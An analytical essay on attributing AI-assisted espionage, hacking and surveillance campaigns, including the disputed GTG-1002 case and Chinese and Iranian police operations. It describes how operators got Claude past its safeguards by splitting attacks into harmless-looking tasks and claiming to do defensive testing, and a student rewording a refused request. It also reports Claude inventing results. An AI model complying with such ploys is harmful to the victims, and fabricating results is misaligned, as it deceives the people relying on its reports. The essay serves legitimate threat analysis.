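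A group known only by a number can still be old and large. Google (2026) has tracked UNC2814 since 2017. Malpedia's *UNC2814*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of malware, lists 53 confirmed intrusions in 42 countries and suspected activity in at least 20 more. Google still called it a suspected Chinese group and kept the number. It did rule out merging UNC2814 with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese-linked group that spies on telephone companies. The Record reported that Google had seen no overlap because the two attack different victims by different methods. Malpedia also lists UNC2814 as DARK CASTLE. Hacking groups have no common register of names, so different names in two reports may refer to the same group.

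Google inferred the purpose of APT27's software from its code. The program sent traffic through three devices in a row, whereas an ordinary VPN typically uses one. It also supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, which suggested that the traffic would appear to come from people's homes. Google concluded that the program probably managed an operational relay box network, a chain of devices that hides where an attack comes from. Such networks make it harder for Google to link accounts to hacking groups, because they hide the internet addresses that connect the two.

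### GTG-20006: hotel Wi-Fi and Ukrainian drones

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006, whose self-repairing malware was described earlier, is the best example of a case that started with an account and led to a well-known hacking group. Anthropic found that it had scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking the kit apart. It also linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so that the owners would not notice it copying their messages. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

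Anthropic described one of the operators as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". The language is weak evidence, since two criminal groups in the same report also spoke Russian. The handle would be useful if it led to a real person, as the handle "cpyy" led CrowdStrike to a photo album, but Anthropic published no such link.

The choice of targets is better evidence. Criminals can sell passwords and payment cards, but most would have no obvious use for Ukrainian diplomats' email or the inner workings of a drone camera. However, the group also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and copied over 300,000 people's identity records and the registration details of half a million companies, which is the sort of data criminals do sell.

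The strongest link to a named group comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported on 31 July 2026 that hackers had tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues. Microsoft called the campaign CaptiveCrunch and attributed it to Storm-2945. "Storm" plus a number is Microsoft's equivalent of UNC, but Microsoft had already placed this cluster inside Midnight Blizzard.

| | Anthropic on GTG-20006 | Microsoft on Storm-2945 |
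|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Changed DNS records (which direct a device to the right server) at three or more suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi | Manipulated DNS and web traffic on guest networks in several countries |
| Infecting the device | ClickFix-style messages, which trick people into running the attacker's commands, for Windows, Android and iOS | ClickFix messages for Windows, with instructions for Android too |
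| Stealing Microsoft 365 accounts | Device code phishing, which gets a victim to approve the attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page | Device code phishing |
| Disabling defences | Malware that froze security updates | A script that locked updates to Microsoft's antivirus |
| Names | A tool called CloudSyncSvc | Malware posing as "Cloud Sync Service", run from a "CloudSync Console" |

The two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign, although Anthropic wrote only that Microsoft had reported on the method used. Both published indicators of compromise, so outsiders can compare the servers and files as well as the techniques.

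Each company also saw something that the other probably could not. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) reports attacks at venues in several US cities and in parts of India and Saudi Arabia. The security company ReliaQuest thought the hackers wanted the accounts of business travellers. Judging by the hotel attacks alone, this could easily have been ordinary corporate crime. Anthropic, however, saw the group combine stolen guest information with data from guests' devices and pick out people connected with Ukraine.

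Microsoft linked Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard based on its past observations of the group. Storm-2945 resembled Storm-2372, a part of Midnight Blizzard that had used device code phishing throughout 2025. Storm-2945 also extracted email in the same way, approached people through commercial messaging apps and targeted similar victims. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR.

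This does not count as two companies independently reaching the same answer, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation and Anthropic relied on public reporting for the name. The main reason to believe the match is Microsoft's record of earlier campaigns, which Anthropic could not have supplied.

Anthropic's report calls its attribution of GTG-20006 "consistent with" public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, and gives no confidence level. The phrase is cautious, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. But the report's section on trends calls GTG-20006 "a state espionage operator" without qualification. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* calls the campaign "Russian-aligned", which could describe the work of a volunteer.

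At least three other explanations remain open:

- **Another Russian service.** Forest Blizzard, which belongs to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), has hijacked DNS traffic through small office and home routers since at least August 2025, as Microsoft (2026) reported in April. Microsoft acknowledged the similarity to CaptiveCrunch but did not explain why it gave it less weight. Drones and military intelligence would interest the GRU at least as much as the SVR.
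- **A contractor, or a criminal with a government customer.** Some of the group's tools were public or second-hand, including a rebranded Android spying program and an open-source WhatsApp library. This would also explain the North African identity records.
- **An imitator.** Microsoft had already described Midnight Blizzard's device code phishing in public, and other hackers use the technique. But an imitator would have had to take a convincing interest in Ukrainian drones, down to days of tedious engineering, on an AI account that it had no reason to expect anyone to read.

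The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for Russian intelligence as a whole than for the SVR in particular. An imitator is the least likely of the three explanations.

### GTG-10007: students in Changsha

Anthropic knew much more about the people behind GTG-10007, but much less about whom they worked for. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One of them had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic did not publish how it learned this, but the student may have asked its chatbot for help with job applications.

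The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It broke into an education-technology company and took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data, then got into a retailer's live systems. It mapped government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It also searched for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

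The best evidence of a government customer is the collection system. Its agents gathered public material such as US military documents, contract notices and regional defence reporting. Another program summarised and scored the results in the style of intelligence reports, then sent the digests to a distribution portal. People seldom build such a portal just for themselves, so the digests were presumably meant for someone to read. Anthropic did not identify the readers, who could have been a ministry, a company hoping to sell to one, or the group itself.

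Other facts make state involvement seem less likely. Someone with a secure post in an intelligence service would have less reason to interview for a hacking job at a private company. An internship at a large security firm is ordinary for a computing student. Although the group scanned networks worldwide, Anthropic found that its hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, where a foreign-intelligence unit would have less reason to steal from a retailer.

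That last finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that the group had retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps the automated workflows took the records without a person directing each step, or the records were so poorly protected that nobody had to break in. Anthropic did not explain the discrepancy, which matters because theft from a foreign government is the part of the case that looks most like espionage.

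The group could have been contractors with an official customer, or freelancers who hoped to find a buyer for what they collected. They could also have been ambitious students who wanted their own collection of working attacks and a good CV, and who committed some theft as well. Some of the domestic intrusions might have been authorised security tests, although Anthropic treated the companies as victims. On Healey's scale, these explanations range from "state-ignored" to "state-ordered". Evidence of a payment, a list of tasks from an official or the portal's user list would quickly narrow that range, while more detail about the malware would not.

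Anthropic called the case "a sustained espionage operation" but avoided "state-sponsored", the term it had applied to GTG-1002 in November 2025. The number it gave the group may still imply a state link, if the first digit stands for a country's state hackers. In the hacking section of the September report, the groups numbered in the 50000s are criminals and a hacktivist, and the Russian espionage group is 20006. The group that includes the students is 10007, apparently in the same series as GTG-1002, which seems to appear there as GTG-10002. CyberScoop's summary wrongly described the operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, when Anthropic had identified two undergraduates among several operators.

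### Is skill still a clue?

These students are also part of Anthropic's case that investigators can no longer use sophistication to tell who is behind an attack. Its clearest example is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen API keys. This person targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name in tens of millions of rows of stolen data. A year or two earlier, an analyst might reasonably have guessed that a team was responsible.

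In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) described a similar finding from Google that same month.

Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, argued that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to determine its origin. Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017) explained why people misjudge sophistication. A hacked company would rather blame a brilliant attacker than its own poor security, and doing so also makes for a better insurance claim. Security firms get more attention for a report on a formidable group. The British phone company TalkTalk suffered several breaches in 2015 and called one of them "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating the hacks arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

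Buchanan wanted analysts to break sophistication into parts. For the technical side, he used a framework by David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency. It grades how hackers obtain, use and test their tools, communicate with them, keep their access and keep their operations secret. Buchanan added speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. Anthropic's claim holds better for some of these parts than for others.

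Attack speed and testing against antivirus products are now weak clues to who is behind an attack. Speed used to suggest practice, but suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, with AI doing much of the work. GTG-20006's agents automatically ran tests against antivirus products that once took a laboratory and patient staff.

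Anthropic's cases show that a wide, fast campaign against many victims no longer implies a state, but they don't show this for the rarest and most expensive operations, such as those that achieve deep persistence. Buchanan's example is the Equation group, which was quite probably part of the National Security Agency. It hid code in the firmware of hard drives from a dozen leading manufacturers, where it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Nothing in Anthropic's cases was as sophisticated as this. Anthropic wrote that they involved familiar kinds of attack, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, carried out on a larger scale and with less labour. The most careful state hackers may not use an American company's model at all.

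Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of state groups and 2% of other attackers could once run such a campaign. By Bayes' rule, seeing one would have multiplied the odds that a state was responsible by 30. If AI raises the shares to 80% and 40%, the factor drops to two, which is about as useful as knowing that the hacker in the earlier example used a VPN.

A crude attack may still come from a state. Buchanan pointed out that capable states sometimes have good reasons to use simple methods.

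Anthropic uses intent instead of sophistication to tell states from criminals, because the two now have similar abilities but different goals. This works when the thief does something revealing with the data. The ShinyHunters affiliates demanded money, and the hacktivist published the stolen data on the dark web. But it works poorly for GTG-10007, where the same people collected military documents and stole from a retailer. It would also mislead an investigator whenever a state hires criminals or a criminal sells to a state. Alex Stamos's objection to companies publicly judging a government's motives also applies to intent.

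### Code that a model wrote

Analysts have long compared the style of malicious code a little as they would handwriting, looking at its comments and spelling, how its programmers name things, and which parts they reuse. When a model writes the code, much of the style comes from the model.

Google described a criminal group's attack code that could bypass two-factor authentication on a widely used administration tool. The script was full of textbook-like explanatory notes and included a made-up severity score. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an attack, though it did not think the model was Gemini. This evidence gave Google some information about the group's methods but did not identify its members.

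The source code of the Russian-linked malware CANFAIL contained comments explaining that certain blocks were never used, apparently because the hackers had asked a model for filler to hide the harmful parts. Microsoft found full developer comments in ChocoShell, a password-stealing script from the CaptiveCrunch campaign, including the reasons for avoiding particular Microsoft detections, and suspected that AI had written that script too. A careful human spy would have deleted those notes. Microsoft attributes the group behind the campaign to the SVR, but an analyst who judged it by such mistakes alone might have thought it was an amateur.

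Shared tools also make it harder to link accounts to known groups. Google found APT31, a Chinese group, trying out an AI hacking tool called Hexstrike, and three months later described a suspected Chinese actor using it against a Japanese technology firm. Others can use the same tool, so this is no reason to treat the two as one group, and Google did not name the later actor. Phishing emails now contain fewer clues as well, because AI models remove the bad grammar that once gave foreign writers away.

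Because GTG-20006 keeps rewriting its malware, file fingerprints also go out of date quickly. Servers, domains, and cover stories, such as the fictional "Acuity Systems, Inc." on the CloudSync login page, last longer because a person chose them or had to pay for them. Analysts on the victim's side will have to rely more on these traces.

The finished code may not reveal who made it, but the provider can see the language in which the user asked for it, the instructions they reuse, and the files in which their agents keep target lists between sessions. If an investigator recovers malware from a victim's computer, the provider may also be able to search its logs for the session that produced it. A match would be far stronger evidence than a similar style. But the log may already be gone. OpenAI, for instance, normally deletes its logs after 30 days, and malware can go unnoticed for much longer.

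## The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to run an espionage campaign, and it blamed the Chinese state. Outsiders usually have to take a provider's word for what its logs contain, because the logs stay on its servers, but a number of security researchers questioned Anthropic's account. Some doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic claimed, and others asked why it blamed China. Evidence on one point does not settle the other, since a criminal or a state could have run a highly automated campaign or a mostly manual one.

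### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the break-ins had succeeded. VentureBeat, which interviewed Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, reported that there were four.

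The group had built a program around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the program split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests.

Claude needed a person's approval to move from scanning to attacking, to use stolen passwords deeper in a network, and to finalize which data to take. In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database's contents, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Overall, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

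Claude also mistakenly reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

In the full report, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic made this attribution "with high confidence". It gave no reasons in either.

### The missing traces

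The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and nothing that defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant who posts as Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, djnn, said it lacked things a threat report normally includes, such as domain names, file fingerprints and the names of the tools. The Stack, which collected these complaints, contrasted the report with one the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity had also concluded that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models, and its report included indicators of compromise.

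In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray described two uses for such traces. An organisation that finds the same tools or attacking computers in its own records can infer that it was a victim too, and researchers can use the traces to test an attribution.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given its indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that other leading AI labs were among the recipients (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

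This only partly answers the complaint. A large security company can search thousands of customers' networks for the traces, but a chemical manufacturer outside the arrangement still can't search its own network, and no one outside the arrangement can test the attribution.

Klein did not explain the choice further in the interview, but there are plausible reasons for it. Publishing a server's address prompts the hackers to abandon it, and the details of a break-in can identify the victim. File fingerprints would also have been less useful than usual because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate testers routinely use, though its server addresses would presumably have been more distinctive.

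In September 2026 Anthropic did publish indicators for several groups, including the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, so an AI company can release such traces if it chooses. The lists cover cases from December 2025 onwards and contain nothing on GTG-1002. Anthropic published no list for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included the two students.

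### Evidence that strangers cannot verify

Even a provider that wanted to publish everything would have a problem with its best evidence. A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and anyone with the same file will get the same code. A victim can therefore check a published fingerprint against a copy of the file that the provider has never touched.

If Anthropic had published the operators' instructions to Claude, readers would have learned a great deal about the campaign, but they would have had only Anthropic's word that the operators wrote them. Anthropic would also have given other hackers a proven way to deceive the model.

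Publishing account records could expose innocent people, because phone numbers, payment details and login addresses are personal data and hackers often use somebody else's. A provider can show these records in confidence to a government or an auditor, but the public then has to trust whoever reviewed them. Anthropic said that it coordinated with the authorities over GTG-1002.

Without releasing raw logs, Anthropic could have supported its attribution by publishing the number of accounts, a chart of their active hours, and the best rival explanation, as Mandiant did for APT1. Outsiders could then have judged whether the conclusion followed from the data, even though they could not have verified the data themselves.

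### The grounds for naming China

The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. A commentary in SC Media raised the same objection but accepted that an unexplained attribution is not necessarily wrong.

China also objected. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the case at the foreign ministry's daily briefing on 14 November, the spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed the accusation as groundless, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*). The denial is almost worthless as evidence, because the ministry would presumably have issued it whether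 or not the accusation was true. But Lin was right that Anthropic had not published any evidence.

Klein, in an interview with CyberScoop, and Graham, in testimony, later gave some of the reasons for the attribution. Between them they described three kinds of clue, and Klein said there was more that he could not share.

The weakest evidence is the hackers' timetable. They worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Rid and Buchanan considered such clues easy to fake. The office hours, lunch breaks and weekends also amount to little more than one clue, and office workers in Taiwan or Singapore would match it too.

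The holiday should be stronger evidence, but neither man named it, although Anthropic had little to lose by identifying it. The dates are also puzzling. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and finished its ten-day investigation before the end of the month. China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. The lull may have been on an earlier holiday, if the accounts were active for months before the attacks began. Or it may have been on 3 September, when Beijing held a military parade but most of the country had an ordinary working day.

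The choice of targets is slightly better evidence. Klein said the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. That is an argument from motive, which Alex Stamos thought companies should keep out of public accusations. Readers can't assess Klein's claim because Anthropic did not name the targets, and technology companies and government agencies in several countries would interest any large intelligence service.

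The best clue is probably the network the group used to disguise its connections. Graham said that technical evidence from this network linked the group to the Chinese Communist Party, and Klein mentioned overlaps with infrastructure used by earlier Chinese state hackers. If other companies had already recorded the same servers in Chinese operations, the link would not depend on Anthropic's judgement alone. But contractors may share or rent such a network, in which case a match would be better evidence of where the hackers came from than of who employed them.

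The published evidence makes a Chinese group the most likely explanation. It supports state sponsorship less strongly, and an outsider with only this evidence could not be highly confident that the state sponsored the group. The evidence Klein held back may justify Anthropic's wording, but only people who have seen it can tell.

The wording has varied. MITRE, a US non-profit, chose a more cautious phrase for its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking techniques.

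| Source | How it described GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report, November 2025 | "Chinese state-sponsored", with no confidence level |
| Anthropic, short post, November 2025 | The same, "with high confidence" |
| Graham's written testimony, December 2025 | "Sponsored" by the Chinese Communist Party in one place, "affiliated with" it in another |
| MITRE ATT&CK | "Likely China nexus" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | A "suspected state-sponsored" campaign, with no country named |

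"Suspected" is weaker than "high confidence", but Anthropic also used the word for state hackers in general in the 2026 report, so it may be a habit of style rather than a change in the company's assessment.

### Would Chinese spies use Claude?

A well-known security researcher called the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic's model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found it odd, because she would have expected state hackers to build something of their own that an American company's investigators couldn't see. She suggested that the hackers wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington.

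Graham answered that the American models were better, partly because US export controls had limited China's supply of advanced chips. Other cases support the narrower claim that Chinese state hackers use American models. OpenAI and Microsoft had already found two such groups in 2024, and Google later reported several more using Gemini. Saade's theory also fits badly with the group's behaviour, because hackers who wanted Anthropic to notice them would have had little reason to spread their work over many accounts and hide behind a private relay network. This removes an objection to the attribution but adds no evidence for it.

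### How much of the work Claude did

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported, quoting Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the case but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, where it had failed and how often people had stepped in.

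Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that building the program around Claude had been the hardest part of the operation and that people had done it. He said the operation was not fully automatic, and that Claude let the operator do work that would otherwise have taken about ten people.

The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not define what it was a percentage of. The full report gives it as a share of "tactical work" in one sentence, then gives the human remainder as a share of "total effort" in the next. Graham described it as a share of the campaign's tasks. In the two examples with timings, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the hours. None of these measures seems to include the time spent building the program, and including it would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot.

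Anthropic's main evidence was speed. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. (Anthropic's short post first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) That speed proves that a program was sending the requests, but not whether Claude or the program's developers decided what to do next. Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which is better evidence that the model was reading the stolen material itself.

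A year later the doubt about autonomy looks much weaker. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 had used a model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 had. That group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. The score comes from Anthropic's own formula, but these details do answer some of Easterly's questions about how the agents operated, though not how often they failed.

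By September 2026 Anthropic was finding similar methods among every kind of hacker it investigated. GTG-10007 had a lead agent that divided the work among many others. By then anyone could download PentAGI, a free framework that does much of what GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. Google reported the same trend from its own data.

These later cases make Anthropic's description of the 2025 campaign believable, and they show that critics who dismissed such operations as hype were wrong about how hacking would develop. They can't confirm the exact percentage for a campaign run on the models of September 2025, and they have no bearing on whether China was responsible.

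### Who gained from the story

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a marketing stunt.

Anthropic did have something to gain. It sells models to security teams, and it ended the report by urging them to use AI for defence. Graham also used the case in Congress to argue for tight controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He said Anthropic was able to catch the hackers because they had to use an American model. That argument depends on the hackers being Chinese and would have been much weaker if they had been an ordinary criminal gang. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models.

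Ben Buchanan's warning about the word "sophisticated" applies here too. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic took about two weeks to notice the attack, Graham replied that the hackers had made a sophisticated and well-funded effort to get around its safeguards. That may well be true, but it is also the explanation that best protects the company.

However, the report was unflattering to Anthropic. It revealed that hackers had used a simple cover story to persuade Claude to attack real organisations, and that Claude had then invented some of its results. A company that only wanted publicity could have published a more flattering account. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the claims are false.

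### Repetition without confirmation

Soon after the report came out, SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution. None did so at the congressional hearing on 17 December, where all four witnesses came from companies. In its letter inviting Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had credited the finding about China to the company's report. Several members nonetheless treated the attribution as settled.

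The story also changed as people repeated it. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed thirty breaches, but Anthropic had claimed thirty targets. Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. But in the hearing, Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described the targets as about thirty American ones.

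The data file for MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites Anthropic's report throughout its list of techniques, so MITRE's catalogue isn't an independent source on the campaign. In Lin's comparison with radar, it repeats the reading of a single radar set.

Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations but did not name them, and victims have their own reasons for keeping quiet. The companies that received the indicators are better placed to confirm the case. Microsoft published its own evidence on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, so outsiders can compare two accounts of GTG-20006. Any company that received the GTG-1002 indicators could do the same by reporting whether the servers match a group it already tracks.

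## Identifying government offices and influence contractors from their work

Anthropic cited the group's working hours, targets and network as its reasons for attributing GTG-1002 to China. Providers often have better evidence in surveillance and propaganda cases, because much of that work is office work. Staff write weekly reports, fill in templates, brief managers and bid for contracts. Some ask a chatbot for help and paste in the real documents to get a usable draft.

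The users of the three Iranian propaganda accounts described earlier had hidden their locations to register, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents carried the branding of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which comes under Iran's culture ministry. Anthropic checked the users against public sources and concluded that each was working "within or on behalf of" a named propaganda institution.

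Users also lie about who they are. A user in China who was drafting the specification for an anti-torpedo system posed as an American defence manufacturer, and Anthropic judged that they were associated with a Chinese one. The lie had an obvious purpose, since it might make the request look acceptable. Footers and lists of recipients do nothing to persuade the model. Users include them because the finished document needs them, so they are better evidence than what users claim about themselves.

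Role-play instructions are weaker evidence because anyone can type them. In two of the surveillance cases below, for example, users told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government.

### A hashtag that almost nobody saw

Office documents become much stronger evidence when they match something on the open web that the user could hardly have known about otherwise. The best example is a single ChatGPT account described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026).

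In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report described a similarly structured campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and listed its hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

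OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right friends and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November they found a version in more natural Japanese, and one YouTube channel had used both. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel had more than four.

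The user asked for the plan before the posts appeared, so they can't have copied it from the web. A stranger would also have been very unlikely to find such an obscure hashtag and write a report about it within days. The user almost certainly had inside knowledge of the campaign.

OpenAI looked for other operations that the user's reports described, with mixed results.

| What the user's reports described | What OpenAI found |
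|---|---|
| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with exactly that name in its logo, which OpenAI had publicly exposed in May 2024 |
| A false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and gravestone | Obituaries from August 2023, which Voice of America had reported that October |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents | Five accounts imitating one of them, Hui Bo, all dating from the same day in December 2024 |
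| Operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident | No public trace to compare |
| Forged documents from a US county court, sent to a social media company | No public trace to compare |

The first two matches are weaker evidence than the hashtag because someone could have read about both operations. The Bluesky accounts are better evidence, although anyone who searched Bluesky for Hui Bo could have noticed them.

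None of these matches identifies the user's employer. The link to the police comes from the reports, which described the work of public security officers, and from the exhibition-hall website. OpenAI had tied that site to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing propaganda network that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI likewise described the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", but named no bureau and gave no confidence level. That description would fit an officer, a civilian clerk or a contractor who wrote up results for the police.

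OpenAI also thought that China's effort as a whole involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This conclusion rests largely on what one user wrote. The user counted 300 operators in their own province and mentioned similar teams in others, but people who report to superiors have reason to make their work sound impressive. However, according to one update, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments, an unflattering figure that an employee has little reason to invent.

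### Police work in China and Iran

Anthropic's case GTG-14021 covers three operations that the company linked to local police and state security bodies in China. In one, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. In another, a police academy student got Claude to write guidance that listed ten private citizens for "control", which covered stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive talks and watching their movements. Claude refused the student's first request but complied with a reworded version.

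In the third operation, a local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual on using AI this way, including a prompt for colleagues to copy.

The database is the best evidence of official work, because outsiders could not normally query it. The manual is nearly as good, since people rarely write one unless the workplace exists. The student is weaker evidence, because a student may be working for the police, hoping to impress them or doing an assignment. Still, the ten people appear to have been real.

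The evidence that the three operations belong together is weaker. Anthropic mentioned one shared technical trace, a commercial VPN exit point that appeared in two of the three cases, but many unrelated customers can use the same exit point. Anthropic wrote that the users were "linked to municipal public and state security organs" and gave no confidence level, so it is unclear whether it meant that one body directed all three operations or that three similar offices happened to use Claude.

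Two Iranian units operated GTG-34007, a group of 16 accounts. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies, but did not name those bodies. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and its staff used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write surveillance tools, including a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer timetable and collected the identities of social media users.

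Both units fed their results into a case-management system called Arman. Its files held a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab headed "action". One unit gave Claude the system's source code so that Claude could build a web interface for it. According to Anthropic, the two units shared no code or staff, so their agreement about Arman is much stronger evidence than two statements from one office would be.

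A software contractor might also have the source code of a government system. But the units vetted candidates for official posts and responded to tasks from senior officials, which a software company would be unlikely to do. High confidence seems reasonable if Anthropic's description of the documents is accurate.

### Contractors in the same trade

Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts in GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that monitored public opinion, belonged to one actor, because the clusters shared infrastructure. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state office.

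The operation turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity, changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a government could carry out. Either a state office or a contractor writing in its client's format could have produced this work, and Anthropic did not explain why it thought a contractor was more likely.

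The attribution of GTG-14010 had a better published reason but was made with only low confidence. The user drafted bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus, as a company would. But the same user also did work that looked like an intelligence service's, trying to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur armed units there and looking for people with relatives still living in Xinjiang. Threatening those relatives would take the cooperation of China's domestic security services.

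OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more cases. In the first, users posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thought they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users had uploaded work reports, including one on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case the platform closed some.

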